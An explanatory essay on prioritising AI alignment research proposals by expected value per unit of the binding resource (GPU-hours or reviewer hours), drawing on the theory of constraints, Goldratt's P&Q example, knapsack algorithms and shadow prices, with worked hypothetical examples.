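# Ranking research proposals by value per unit of the scarcest resource

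## Why the scarcest resource should set the ranking

A research organisation usually has more promising proposals than it can carry out. One way to choose among them, taken from factory management and accounting, is to estimate the value each proposal would produce, divide that by how much of the organisation's scarcest resource it would use, and start with the highest ratio. This rule matters more than it used to for AI alignment research, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, because AI agents can now produce proposals and code faster than anyone can check them.

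### When a limit binds

The organisation turns ideas, code, computing, senior attention and calendar time into results that other people can rely on. Computing is measured in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one AI chip (a GPU) in use for one hour, but chip models differ in speed, so the figure means little without the model's name. Senior attention is measured in reviewer hours, the hours a senior researcher spends judging a proposal, steering a project or checking a result. The research queue consists of proposals and unfinished projects waiting for any of these inputs.

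Projects need these inputs in different proportions, so an organisation that tries to do everything in its queue will typically run out of one input while it still has plenty of the others. A limit binds if relaxing it would let the organisation produce more value, and is slack otherwise. The gain from one extra unit is the limit's shadow price. "Scarcest" therefore means the tightest limit and has little to do with raw quantity. A group with 40 reviewer hours a week and 20,000 GPU-hours can still be short of GPU-hours if its projects are large training runs that need little supervision.

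*A Systems Approach to Operational and Business Decision-Making* (Pretorius, 2019) quotes an argument from the management literature that every real system has at least one constraint, since otherwise it would produce an infinite amount of whatever it is meant to produce. This is true but fairly weak, because the constraint may be a lack of customers, and two constraints may bind at once. In research, the constraint could also be a lack of proposals worth running, in which case no ranking will help much.

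Ranking by value per dollar goes wrong when money cannot quickly buy the missing input. Suppose a hypothetical team has 100 reviewer hours this month and a reserved cluster that provides 100,000 GPU-hours, and it prices a reviewer hour at $150 and a GPU-hour at $3. A hands-on study needs 20 reviewer hours and 1,000 GPU-hours, or $6,000. An automated sweep of experiments needs 5 reviewer hours and 4,000 GPU-hours, or $12,750. If the two are equally valuable, the hands-on study offers more than twice as much value per dollar. But the team pays the same for salaries and the cluster whichever it chooses. If it has many proposals of each kind, it can finish twenty sweeps, but only five hands-on studies before it runs out of reviewer hours, with 95,000 GPU-hours left unused.

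Ranking by total value is a cruder mistake. A project worth as much as three sweeps but needing all 100 reviewer hours would rank first and displace twenty sweeps.

Given a year, the team could give up part of the cluster to hire another senior researcher. Money would then be the limit that all the projects share, and value per dollar would be the right ratio. Which ranking is right therefore depends largely on how long it takes to turn money into the scarcest resource.

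### The factory version

The best-known form of this idea is the theory of constraints, which the management writer Eliyahu Goldratt developed from the 1980s on. In *Throughput Accounting*, Dugdale and Jones (1998) describe how it began with production software, moved to an interest in bottleneck machines, and became a general doctrine about whatever limits a business. Goldratt's procedure has five steps: find the constraint, get as much as possible out of it, make all other activity serve it, expand it, and start again once something else becomes the constraint.

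The accountancy body ACCA explains the steps with scenes from Goldratt's novel *The Goal*. A plant manager notices that a critical machine stands idle during breaks, and has workers set it up before they leave so it keeps running. The plant adds capacity only later, by borrowing old machines from a sister plant. ACCA warns against jumping straight to expansion, because the bottleneck often has unused capacity already.

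The third step is the hardest to accept. Machines that are not the bottleneck must stand idle some of the time, because giving them more work only adds to the pile of half-finished goods. The same is true of GPUs when reviewer hours are the scarcest resource. A manager who fills every spare GPU with extra runs only adds to the backlog of unread results.

Goldratt's standard teaching example, published in 1990, is a small factory that makes two products, P and Q, on four machines. Each machine is available for 2,400 minutes a week, and the factory costs $6,000 a week to run, whatever it makes. The figures come from *The P & Q Question Explained* and its worked answer, in A Guide to Implementing the Theory of Constraints.

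| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly demand | 100 | 50 |
| Selling price | $90 | $100 |
| Materials | $45 | $40 |
| Margin per unit | $45 | $60 |
| Minutes on machine A | 15 | 10 |
| Minutes on machine B | 15 | 30 |
| Minutes on machine C | 15 | 5 |
| Minutes on machine D | 15 | 5 |

Machine B doesn't have the 3,000 minutes it would need to meet all the demand, though the other three machines would have time to spare. Meeting all the demand would bring in $7,500 in margin and leave a profit of $1,500.

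The factory has to choose, and *P&Q Answer*, from A Guide to Implementing the Theory of Constraints, shows that it loses $300 a week if it makes Q first. Q looks better on every ordinary measure: it has the higher price, the cheaper materials and the higher margin, and it takes 50 minutes of total machine time against 60 for P. But 50 units of Q take 1,500 minutes on machine B, and the remaining 900 minutes are enough for only 60 units of P. The margin is $3,000 from Q and $2,700 from P, against an operating cost of $6,000.

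P earns $45 in 15 minutes on machine B, or $3 a minute, and Q earns $60 in 30, or $2 a minute. Making P first uses 1,500 minutes for 100 units and leaves 900 minutes for 30 units of Q. The total margin is $4,500 plus $1,800, or $6,300, and the second part of the *P&Q Answer* gives a profit of $300 a week. *The P&Q Problem* (Kanz, 2020), an interactive version of the puzzle, has the same overload on machine B and the same best achievable profit. The second plan earns $600 more than the first because it moves 600 minutes of machine B from Q to P, where each minute earns a dollar more.

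The ranking of the products depends on which machine is the bottleneck. If machine A had been overloaded instead, Q would have earned $6 per minute of machine A's time and P $3, so Q should have gone first.

People seem to find this difficult. Pretorius gave an adapted version to 1,866 master's students, most of them working managers, a few weeks before an operations course. Only 8.4 per cent picked the more profitable product. Guessing at random among the four possible answers would have done about three times as well, so most students had evidently reasoned their way to the wrong product. The answers came from an unsupervised preparation exercise, so they are weak evidence about how managers decide when their own money is involved, but they do suggest that people without training tend to choose by margin per unit.

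Pretorius's second question is closer to the present situation in research. One consultant offers to cut 25 minutes from tasks on machines that already have spare time, for 3,000 rand. Another offers to cut one minute from a task on the bottleneck, while adding three minutes elsewhere, for 5,000 rand. The first offer is worth nothing because it would not let the factory sell any more units. The second would allow between three and four more units a week and, on Pretorius's figures, pay for itself in about 20 weeks. Only 11.3 per cent of the students answered correctly. A laboratory that buys faster coding tools while its finished experiments wait for a reviewer is making the same mistake as a factory that accepts the first offer.

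Goldratt did not invent the ratio. Pretorius finds it in a 1981 accounting textbook by Charles Horngren, which recommends the product with the biggest contribution "per unit of the limiting factor". In 1988 two British consultants, David Galloway and David Waldron, began publishing a version they called throughput accounting, which ranks products by selling price minus material cost, divided by time on the key resource. Goldratt's followers in Britain disowned throughput accounting, although Dugdale and Jones judge it to be largely a restatement of the textbook rule.

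Throughput accounting does add a position on costs. ACCA explains that a firm cannot hire and dismiss workers by the day, so nearly every cost except materials is fixed in the short run and should stay out of the ranking. A research team's salaries and reserved chips should stay out for the same reason. Critics called the method short-termist, and Waldron cheerfully agreed. Dugdale and Jones trace this insistence on the short term to Waldron's first close experience of accounting, while managing a group of US companies in severe financial difficulty. The rule in general can fairly be called short-term, because the ratio is for deciding how to use the capacity an organisation has now. Deciding whether to acquire more requires a separate calculation.

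Research is also less predictable than production in the P and Q factory. The factory's managers know their margins to the dollar and can make the same product a hundred times, while a research project happens once and may produce nothing. Research therefore needs an expected value instead of a margin, calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. The ranking still divides this value by the amount of the scarcest resource each project uses, but a bad estimate of the value now does as much damage as choosing the wrong resource.

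### What alignment research is short of

Some inputs to alignment research have recently become plentiful. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) describe progress on such failures as still limited by human researcher time, and they built AI agents to take over the work. Each agent searches the literature, proposes a training method and tests it in about 30 minutes on one H200 chip. Across ten failures, including deception, the agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. An idea and a first test of it now take roughly half an H200-hour, plus the cost of running the agent.

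At that price a team can fill its research queue overnight. What it runs short of next is a matter of dispute.

The scarcest resource may be judgement. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, a planning note from March, Africa (2026) sorts the work into four kinds. Africa expects well-specified execution, such as running a known benchmark on a new model, to be almost fully automated within 6 to 12 months, and open-ended technical work inside a domain to be automated later. Africa expects a shortage in the other two kinds, turning vague worries into precise questions and deciding which directions matter. AI is predicted to roughly double what researchers can do when formulating those questions, with no bigger jump for 18 months. Africa recommends that funders stop paying for implementation capacity.

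The support for this is uneven. For execution, Africa cites benchmark scores and reports from the labs. For problem formulation, it calls the quantitative evidence "Thin!" and relies on the fact that three of five research agendas explicitly state that they lack crisp questions. For strategic judgement, the main evidence is that nobody has claimed to automate it.

In Chen and colleagues' experiment, giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results. This is weaker evidence against Africa than it first appears, because the agents were also given finished benchmarks. Somebody had already decided what would count as deception and how to score it, which is the step Africa thinks is scarce. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, also groups metric design with conceptual research, which is harder to automate because there is no verifiable signal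 of progress, and argues that cheap experiments make good metrics more valuable. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, a post on the forum LessWrong, urges the field to hand over the measurable tasks but leaves the choice of metrics to people.

Time to check research may be as scarce as time to formulate it. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that alignment research includes many tasks that people find hard to supervise. Automating it could therefore produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments, even if no AI system is trying to sabotage the work. If they are right, an organisation cannot safely save reviewer hours by checking less.

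Both arguments support using reviewer hours as the denominator. However, the same senior people also spend time formulating good questions, before there is a proposal to rank. Each hour they spend sorting a long queue of mediocre proposals leaves them one less hour to write a better one.

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, argues instead that structural barriers are the main obstacle to useful automation of alignment research, and that overcoming them depends on building institutional capacity. It disputes the belief that alignment research will speed up in step with AI capabilities, which has led some forecasters to expect most alignment work to happen within a critical period of 6 to 12 months. Institutional capacity is hard to use in a ranking by ratio because, unlike GPU-hours or reviewer hours, it has no obvious unit,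 and a proposal does not use up a measurable amount of it. An organisation held back by structural barriers probably gains more from removing them than from reordering its queue of proposals.

The third candidate is the capacity to test ideas, for which there is survey evidence, though it covers science in general. Scientists surveyed for *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, said AI saved them almost seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. Hall gives more detailed figures in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. Of 637 scientists, 44 per cent said their main bottleneck had shifted over two years towards later stages such as experiments and data collection, and 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Among those who saved time, 46 per cent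 spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output.

The survey recruited from online panels, which may have over-represented heavy AI users. A growing backlog could also consist of either good ideas that deserve a test or plausible filler. Mihai Codreanu, who co-led the study, told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that it had not examined the quality of the hypotheses, though many seemed worth considering. Codreanu also said that fields that can test ideas entirely on computers have an easier time but still run into limits on computing, large simulations and good data. Much of alignment research can test ideas this way, so the ranking would again divide value by GPU-hours.

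Two other publications from AI developers are consistent with this view but don't prove it. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) treats validation of AI-generated ideas as the biggest new question for science funders. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study of academic users of ChatGPT, found that 98 per cent of survey respondents expect AI to speed up discovery in their field, most often because research tasks will take less time. Liao, Shan and Chatterji caution that speeding up some tasks may do little for overall progress if other essential tasks remain bottlenecks.

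A team can look for its scarcest resource by checking where its work is waiting. Approved projects that cannot get chips suggest a shortage of GPU-hours, and finished runs that nobody has read suggest a shortage of reviewer hours. These signs can mislead when there is too much work in the system. ACCA notes that pushing too much work into a bottleneck clogs the whole system and produces what look like new bottlenecks, so a team with too many agent-written proposals may need to stop the excess before it can tell which bottleneck is real.

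## Choosing projects when one resource is limited

An organisation that knows its scarcest resource still has to pick a set of projects that fits within the limit. This is the knapsack problem of choosing which items to pack, given the value and weight of each and a cap on total weight. George Dantzig, a mathematician at the Rand Corporation, illustrated it in *Discrete-Variable Extremum Problems* (1957) with a hiker who will carry no more than 70 lb and must choose among a bed roll, cans of food and Geiger counters. *Knapsack problems* (Cacchiani, Iori and colleagues, 2022), a survey that quotes the example, traces the problem back more than a century. For a research queue, the items are proposals and the weight of each is the GPU-hours or reviewer hours it needs.

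Number the proposals from 1 to n. Proposal i has an expected value vᵢ and uses cᵢ units of the scarce resource, and the organisation has L units in all. Let xᵢ be 1 if the organisation runs proposal i and 0 if it doesn't. The task is to

maximise v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + … + vₙxₙ

subject to c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ ≤ L, where every xᵢ is 0 or 1.

The last condition, that a project runs whole or not at all, makes this the 0/1 knapsack problem. In *The Knapsack Problem*, an introduction for managers, Bartholdi (2008) points out two further assumptions: the decisions are independent except that they draw on the same resource, and the figures stay fixed while the manager decides. Research fits neither assumption well, since projects overlap and value scores are partly guesswork, but the simple case has to come first.

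The five proposals below are hypothetical. Value is in arbitrary points, and the GPU-hours are on H200 chips.

| Proposal | Value | Thousand GPU-hours | Reviewer hours | Value per thousand GPU-hours | Value per reviewer hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: large training run | 60 | 60 | 10 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| B: red-teaming sweep (automated attacks on a model to find failures) | 40 | 10 | 40 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
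| C: interpretability replication (repeating a study of a model's inner workings) | 30 | 20 | 15 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| D: conceptual safety argument | 24 | 2 | 48 | 12.0 | 0.5 |
| E: monitor benchmark (a test for systems that watch AI for misbehaviour) | 36 | 30 | 12 | 1.2 | 3.0 |

Suppose the team has 62 thousand GPU-hours and more reviewer time than it can use. It ranks the proposals by value per GPU-hour, which gives the order D, B, C, E, A, and accepts them in that order until it reaches the limit. The first four use 2 + 10 + 20 + 30 = 62 thousand GPU-hours and are worth 130 points in total, which leaves no GPU-hours for A, the most valuable proposal in the table.

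A team that chose by total value would start with A. That would leave 2,000 GPU-hours, enough only for D, so the total value would be 84.

### Why the ratio works

The rule is easiest to justify if the team can run part of a project, with half the GPU-hours producing half the value. The team then goes down the list as before and gives the first project that doesn't fit whatever GPU-hours are left. Dantzig proved that no other plan produces more total value.

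The proof uses an exchange argument. If a plan uses the whole limit but departs from the rule, some project k is short of full funding while another project j, with a lower ratio, has some. Moving some GPU time from j to k gains vₖ/cₖ and loses vⱼ/cⱼ for each GPU-hour moved. Because k has the higher ratio, the move raises the plan's total value without using more GPU-hours, so the original plan was not the best one. Only a plan that follows the ratios leaves no swap that would add value. Swaps between projects with equal ratios don't change the total.

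The same argument applies to the limit of 62 thousand GPU-hours. D, B, C and E use exactly that amount, so the plan is the same whether or not part-funding is allowed. No other choice from the table can beat 130.

In practice, half a project is rarely worth half the value. Bartholdi's example is a bicycle tool, which is useless if you pack only half of it. A training run that stops halfway may be just as useless. Half of a red-teaming sweep comes closer to being worth half the value, because half the attacks will still find some of the failures.

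### Where it fails

If the team had one thousand fewer GPU-hours, or 61 thousand in total, D, B and C would still fit and would use 32 thousand. The remaining 29 thousand would be too few for E, which needs 30 thousand, or A, which needs 60 thousand. The rule would therefore yield 94 points and leave almost half the GPU-hours unused. The best choice would be B, C and E, which use 60 thousand GPU-hours and are worth 106 points, even though this leaves out D, the proposal with by far the highest ratio.

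Indivisible projects also make the value of extra capacity very uneven. If the team could run part of E, the last thousand GPU-hours would be worth 1.2 points. With whole projects, going from 61 to 62 thousand raises the best total from 106 to 130, a gain of 24. The next 29 thousand add nothing. The total rises again at 92 thousand, when the team can run A, B, C and D for 154 points. A shadow price taken from the ratio list is a reasonable guide to large changes in capacity, but it can be badly wrong about small ones.

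The loss can be much worse than 12 points. Chekuri's lecture notes, *Approximation Algorithms*, give an example with two projects and a limit of 100 units. One project uses 1 unit and is worth 2 points, and the other uses 100 units and is worth 100 points. The small project has twice the value per unit, so it is chosen first, and the large one no longer fits. The team gets 2 points instead of 100, and the gap grows if the limit and the large project are scaled up together.

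A simple fix is to compare the total value of the set chosen by ratio with the value of the best single project that fits within the limit, and run whichever is worth more. This gives 100 in the two-project case, and always gives at least half of the best possible total.

To see why, let k be the first project on the list that doesn't fit, vₖ its value, and G the combined value of the projects before it. If projects could be part-funded, the best plan would be those earlier projects plus a fraction of k, which is worth at most G + vₖ. The best plan with whole projects (the optimum) can't be worth more than that, so either G or vₖ must be at least half the optimum. The most valuable single project is worth at least vₖ, so the repaired rule always achieves at least half the optimum.

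*0-1 Knapsack problem*, a chapter in Martello and Toth's 1990 book on knapsack problems, shows that the guarantee cannot be stronger. In a slightly altered version of their example, the limit is 100 units, two projects each need 50 units and are worth 50, and a third needs 1 unit and is worth 2. The rule takes the small project and one of the large ones, for a total value of 52, while the two large projects together are worth 100. The repair doesn't help, because the best single project is worth only 50. It also doesn't help with 61 thousand GPU-hours in the table, because A alone is worth only 60.

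Martello and Toth also describe a more practical improvement, continuing down the list after the first project that doesn't fit and adding any that do. A team would do this anyway. It still needs to check the best single project, because in Chekuri's example there is nothing further down the list to add.

### Why small projects make the error small

All these failures involve projects that take up a large part of the limit. Bartholdi gives a bound that a team can calculate for its own queue. The loss is at most the unused capacity multiplied by the ratio of the first project that didn't fit. With 61 thousand GPU-hours, that is 29 × 1.2, or 34.8 points. The true loss was 12 points, so the bound is cautious, but it is easy to calculate.

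Chekuri proves more generally that if no project needs more than a share ε of the limit, the rule achieves at least 1 − ε of the best total. The first project that does not fit needs at most that share, so the projects before it fill at least 1 − ε of the limit. Those projects have the highest ratios, so their average value per unit is at least as high as in the best part-funded plan. A team whose largest proposal takes 5 per cent of its quarterly GPU-hours therefore loses at most 5 per cent of the best total by following the list.

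*0-1 Knapsack in Nearly Quadratic Time* (Jin, 2023) uses the fact that the number of projects that differ between the best set and the ratio-ordered one is at most twice the largest single cost, counted in whole units. This limit doesn't help with the table, which has only five projects and a largest cost of 60. But if a team budgets senior review in whole days and no project needs more than four, the two sets differ by at most eight projects, even if the queue has hundreds of proposals, and mistakes in the ordering matter mainly near the cut-off.

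### Finding the best set exactly

A team with only a few proposals can check every combination. Five proposals have 32 subsets. *A Data-Driven Framework for Identifying and Prioritizing RPA Opportunities in Healthcare Processes* (2026) checks all 4,096 subsets of twelve projects to automate routine hospital paperwork. At the smallest budget, the best set leaves out patient registration, which has the fifth-highest suitability score, and includes staff credentialing, which is cheaper and leaves enough money for another project. The paper concludes that a sorted list cannot replace the calculation. However, its lists rank by suitability score and by total value, neither of which is divided by cost, so the case against ranking by value per unit of cost is weaker than this conclusion suggests.

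The hospital study also illustrates how quickly returns can fall. Raising spending from $390,000 to $700,000 adds an estimated $1.73 million in value over three years, but the next $330,000 adds only $1.01 million.

Checking every subset soon becomes impossible. Forty proposals have more than a trillion subsets. Dynamic programming, which the mathematician Richard Bellman applied to the problem in the 1950s, avoids most of the work by solving smaller versions first and storing the answers. Let F(i, b) be the best total the team can get from the first i proposals with b units of the resource. The team either leaves out proposal i or includes it, so

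F(i, b) = the larger of F(i − 1, b) and vᵢ + F(i − 1, b − cᵢ),

where the team can include the proposal only if cᵢ is no more than b.

With 61 thousand GPU-hours and the proposals in the order D, B, C, E, A, the step for E compares leaving it out with including it. Leaving E out gives 94 points, the value of D, B and C. Including it gives 36 points and leaves 31 thousand GPU-hours for the other three. The best use of those hours is B and C, which add 70 points for a total of 106. At the last step, including A would give 60 points and leave too few GPU-hours for any other proposal, so the best total remains 106.

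The calculation fills in a table with a row for each of the n proposals and a column for each of the L units of the limit, so the running time is proportional to n × L. For forty proposals and 61 units, the table has about 2,400 entries. If the team counted single GPU-hours instead of thousands, L would be a thousand times larger, and so would the table. Bartholdi notes that precision adds more to the work than the number of items does. This is why the knapsack problem still counts as hard in theory (NP-hard), although most practical cases are easy.

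Theorists are still reducing the running time. *Bounded Knapsack in Truly Subquadratic Time* (Zhou, 2026) gives an exact method whose time grows roughly with the number of items plus the largest single resource requirement raised to the power 1.961. Earlier methods had a power of about 2, and a widely used conjecture implied that no method could do appreciably better, until new algorithms for a related problem removed that obstacle. *A Note on Truly Subquadratic Time FPTAS for Knapsack* (Chen, Lian and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar improvement for methods that accept a small, chosen error. If the largest requirement is 1,000 units, lowering the power from 2 to 1.961 cuts that part of the work by about a quarter, before counting the overheads that such formulas leave out. This reduction makes no practical difference for a queue of forty proposals.

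So computing time is a weak reason to prefer the ratio list. Bartholdi gives better ones. When a proposal's value or resource requirement changes, the team can move it up or down the list and leave the rest alone. When the figures are very rough, an exact optimum is of little use because it is optimal for the wrong numbers. Researchers can also debate a ratio, but it is hard to debate a solver's result that excludes D because the limit fell by one thousand GPU-hours. A sensible compromise is to order the queue by ratio and run the exact calculation as a check, paying attention to projects near the cut-off and any unused capacity.

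The exact formulation is more attractive when software makes similar choices thousands of times. *Knapsack RL* (2025) uses it to divide computing among practice problems when training a language model. The standard method makes the same number of attempts at every problem. Using the knapsack formulation to divide the same total number of attempts unevenly raised a small mathematics model's score from 39.8 to 45.5 at the lowest budget tested. Across budgets, the standard method needed roughly twice the computing to do as well.

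### The same proposals with reviewer hours scarce

Suppose the team has plenty of GPU-hours but only 77 reviewer hours. The last column of the table gives the order A, E, C, B, D, the reverse of the order for GPU-hours. The first four proposals use 10 + 12 + 15 + 40 = 77 reviewer hours and are worth 166 points. They use all the available hours, so this is again the best possible set.

The large training run (A) now ranks first and the conceptual argument (D) last, the reverse of their earlier positions, although the estimated value of each is unchanged. A needs very little senior attention for what it produces. D needs almost no computing, but it takes 48 hours of a senior person's time.

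Choosing by total value would have picked the same four proposals here, so it loses nothing when reviewer hours are scarce, but it loses 46 points when GPU-hours are. Dividing by the wrong resource loses points in both cases. A team short of reviewer hours that followed the GPU ranking, skipping whatever didn't fit, would run D, C and E for 90 points instead of 166. A team short of GPU-hours that followed the reviewer ranking would run A and D for 84 points instead of 130.

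Each of these answers depends on the other resource being ample. The set worth 130 needs 115 reviewer hours and the set worth 166 needs 120 thousand GPU-hours, so a team facing both limits could run neither set.

### Does the rule favour small projects?

One objection to ranking by ratio is that it will lead an organisation to fill up with small projects that use little of the scarce resource, and never to attempt anything ambitious.

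Size alone has no effect on a ratio. If one project uses ten times as much of the scarce resource as another and is worth ten times as much, the two tie. "Small" is also ambiguous when projects use several resources. D is the smallest proposal in GPU-hours and the largest in reviewer hours. A large project ranks lower when it produces less value per unit of the scarce resource, and in that case it usually should. With 62 thousand GPU-hours, the team would have to drop B, C and E, worth 106 points in total, to make room for A, worth 60.

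*Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) gives some evidence from a similar problem, choosing which AI tests to run on a limited budget. On MMLU, a large test divided into subjects, a method that ignored cost spent small budgets on a few large subjects. Taking the cheapest subjects first did slightly better than one cost-aware method at three budgets, between 2 and 5 per cent of the full cost, and slightly worse at the other four. Cheap subjects did well because many predict the overall results almost as well as carefully chosen ones. Research proposals are unlikely to be as interchangeable, so this evidence supports dividing value by cost, but not choosing the cheapest proposals regardless of value.

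The objection is right about cases like Chekuri's, where a trivial project shuts out a large one by using a little of the budget. This happens because projects can't be split, and checking the best single project or running the exact calculation will catch it. Indivisibility can also work against small projects, as when the best set for 61 thousand GPU-hours leaves out D.

A short budget period creates another version of the problem. A team that allocates 30 thousand GPU-hours each month, with no carryover, can never run A, however valuable it becomes, because A needs two months' supply. Allocating by the quarter, or letting teams save GPU-hours, would make A feasible, though its value per GPU-hour would still have to be high enough for it to be selected.

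The other distortion comes from uncounted use of the scarce resource. Suppose reviewer hours are scarce, and a small proposal is worth 6 points and needs 1 hour of supervision, while a large one is worth 40 points and needs 10 hours. The small one ranks higher, at 6 points per hour compared with 4. But if a senior researcher also spends 3 hours on every project, reading the proposal and checking the final write-up, the totals are 4 hours and 13 hours. The small proposal then produces 1.5 points per hour and the large one about 3.1. The remedy is to include the 3 hours in each project's total. Giving large projects a bonus would be worse, because it would also help those that use reviewers' time poorly.

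## Choosing projects when several resources are limited

Suppose the team with the five proposals has only 62 thousand GPU-hours on H200 chips and 77 reviewer hours. Each of its rankings now leads to a set that exceeds one of the limits. Ranking by value per GPU-hour picks D, B, C and E, which need 115 reviewer hours. Ranking by value per reviewer hour picks A, E, C and B, which need 120 thousand GPU-hours. The best set that fits both limits is worth 106 points. If the team instead goes down either list and skips any proposal that would break a limit, it gets only 90 points from the first list (D, C and E) or 84 from the second (A and D).

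Research projects usually have several limits. In *EverMine*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set seven for each run of an AI agent that searches for trading signals, including $10 of model cost, 1,000 submissions, 16 CPU core-hours and 48 hours of running time. A run stops new research when it reaches any one of them. If an agent runs out of submissions first, its leftover CPU time has no value. Choosing is harder when proposals in the same research queue are limited by different resources.

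### Rationing capital

Firms face this problem when they ration capital because they have more worthwhile investments than money to spend on them. A firm may have a separate budget for each year. In *Three Problems in Rationing Capital*, Lorie and Savage (1955) considered how to choose the most valuable set of projects when each needs outlays in two periods and the set must stay within both budgets. A later article, *A Myopic Capital Budgeting Model*, credits them with stimulating the use of mathematical programming, which maximises a quantity subject to limits, for such decisions. Weingartner took that approach in *Mathematical programming and the analysis of capital budgeting problems* (1963).

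McGraw Hill's *Capital Rationing Models*, a textbook supplement, gives an example in which ranking projects by value per dollar fails. A firm can invest $10 million in each of two years. Two projects cost $5 million each at the start and have the highest value per dollar, so the ranking selects them, for a total net present value (income minus costs, discounted for delay) of $28 million. But a third project, which costs $10 million, pays back $30 million in time to finance a fourth, and those two are worth $34 million together. The ranking misses this because it accounts only for the first year's budget. The supplement treats a 12-person design department as another such limit, so the method is not limited to money.

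### Putting a price on each resource

GPU-hours and reviewer hours are hard to weigh together because they have different units. Suppose the team's director subtracts a set number of points from a project's value for each thousand GPU-hours it uses, and another set number for each reviewer hour. If these deductions are too small, the projects that still have positive value will need more than the team has, and if they are too large, some GPUs or reviewers will be idle. At the right level, the projects worth running use exactly what is available. The deductions are then called shadow prices, and each one equals the value per unit that the team would gain from a little more of that resource.

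The prices and the plan must satisfy conditions called complementary slackness. If some of a resource is left over, its price must be zero, because another unit would go unused. A project worth more than its fees gets full funding and a project worth less gets none, so the team part-funds a project only if its value equals its fees. *Critical Ratios and Efficient Allocation* (Weinstein and Zeckhauser, 1973) describes the same arrangement for public projects: an agency carries out those with positive net value after resource costs, and they use up exactly the available amount of every resource that has a positive price. With a single resource, the price is the value per unit at the cutoff in the ranked list.

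In symbols, let proposal i have value Vᵢ and use Gᵢ thousand GPU-hours and Rᵢ reviewer hours, and let K and H be the two limits. The task is to

maximise V₁x₁ + V₂x₂ + … + Vₙxₙ

subject to G₁x₁ + G₂x₂ + … + Gₙxₙ ≤ K and R₁x₁ + R₂x₂ + … + Rₙxₙ ≤ H,

where every xᵢ is again 0 or 1. This is the multidimensional knapsack problem. Its linear relaxation lets each xᵢ take any value from 0 to 1, which turns it into a linear programme that a spreadsheet can solve.

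Every linear programme has a partner, its dual, which looks for prices instead of a plan. Here the dual chooses a price λ for a thousand GPU-hours, a price μ for a reviewer hour and a surplus uᵢ for each proposal, none of them negative, so as to

minimise λK + μH + u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ

subject to λGᵢ + μRᵢ + uᵢ ≥ Vᵢ for every proposal.

Any prices and surpluses that meet these conditions put a ceiling on the value of every possible plan. Each project is worth at most its fees plus its surplus, and a plan's total fees can't exceed λK + μH, the price of the team's whole capacity. The dual problem is to find the lowest such ceiling. By strong duality, a standard theorem, that ceiling equals the value of the best relaxed plan.

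Another way to use the prices is to move the limits into the quantity being maximised. *Cutting Slack* (2025), a paper on quantum optimisation, does this for any number of resources. With two, the result is

(V₁ − λG₁ − μR₁)x₁ + … + (Vₙ − λGₙ − μRₙ)xₙ + λK + μH.

The last two terms are the same whatever the team chooses. Once the prices are fixed, the team can therefore judge each project on its own, by whether the expression in its bracket is positive. This is the case when V is greater than λG + μR, or equivalently when the score

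V / (λG + μR)

is above 1. The score is still value divided by resource use, but the denominator now combines both resources. If reviewer hours are plentiful, μ is zero and the score gives the same order as value per GPU-hour. In work on larger problems, *Randomized heuristic repair for large-scale multidimensional knapsack problem* (2024) reports an earlier argument that prices from the dual are the most effective weights for such a score.

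### The five proposals under both limits

A solver finds the prices for the five proposals at once, and they are easy to check by hand. A and D turn out to be the two projects that exactly break even. A uses 60 thousand GPU-hours and 10 reviewer hours and is worth 60 points, while D uses 2 thousand and 48 and is worth 24. So

60λ + 10μ = 60
2λ + 48μ = 24.

The solution is λ = 12/13 (about 0.92 points per thousand GPU-hours) and μ = 6/13 (about 0.46 points per reviewer hour). At these rates, the other three proposals are worth more than the GPU-hours and reviewer hours they would use.

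| Proposal | Value | Fees at shadow prices | Surplus | Score | Share funded in the relaxed plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: red-teaming sweep | 40 | 27.7 | 12.3 | 1.44 | 100% |
| C: interpretability replication | 30 | 25.4 | 4.6 | 1.18 | 100% |
| E: monitor benchmark | 36 | 33.2 | 2.8 | 1.08 | 100% |
| A: large training run | 60 | 60.0 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.7% |
| D: conceptual safety argument | 24 | 24.0 | 0 | 1.00 | 20.3% |

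B, C and E use 60 thousand GPU-hours and 67 reviewer hours. The remaining 2 thousand GPU-hours and 10 reviewer hours are enough for small parts of A and D, which bring the total to 112.46 points. The dual has the same total, with 57.23 points from the GPU-hours, 35.54 from the reviewer hours and 19.69 from the three surpluses. No relaxed plan can score higher, because the dual total is an upper bound on all of them.

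D came first on the GPU list and A came first on the reviewer list, but they now tie for last. Each uses little of one resource and a great deal of the other, which a ranking on one resource can't show.

If the team can only run whole projects, it drops the two partial projects and keeps B, C and E, for 106 points. A check of all 32 combinations confirms that this is the best whole-project set. Even without the check, the team would know it was at most 6.46 points short of the best.

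The prices come from solving the problem, so they are not a shortcut to the answer. The economist Jack Hirshleifer made this complaint about the discount rate, the price of having money sooner, in a firm with rationed capital. In *Equivalent Mathematical Programming Models of Pure Capital Rationing*, Bradley and Frey quote his remark that the rate "cannot be discovered until the solution is attained". They add that William Baumol and Richard Quandt found the same difficulty in the Lorie-Savage and Weingartner formulation.

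The prices are more useful later, when a new proposal arrives. If it needs 8 thousand GPU-hours and 10 reviewer hours, those resources are worth 12 points at these prices. A proposal worth less than that probably shouldn't displace anything in the plan, and the team can judge this without solving the whole problem again.

### How many projects get part of their funding

The relaxed plan part-funds two projects under two limits. This fits a theorem, quoted in *Multistage Knapsack* (2019), that any basic solution under k limits has at most k part-funded projects. A basic solution is a corner of the set of possible plans, and there is always a best plan at a corner.

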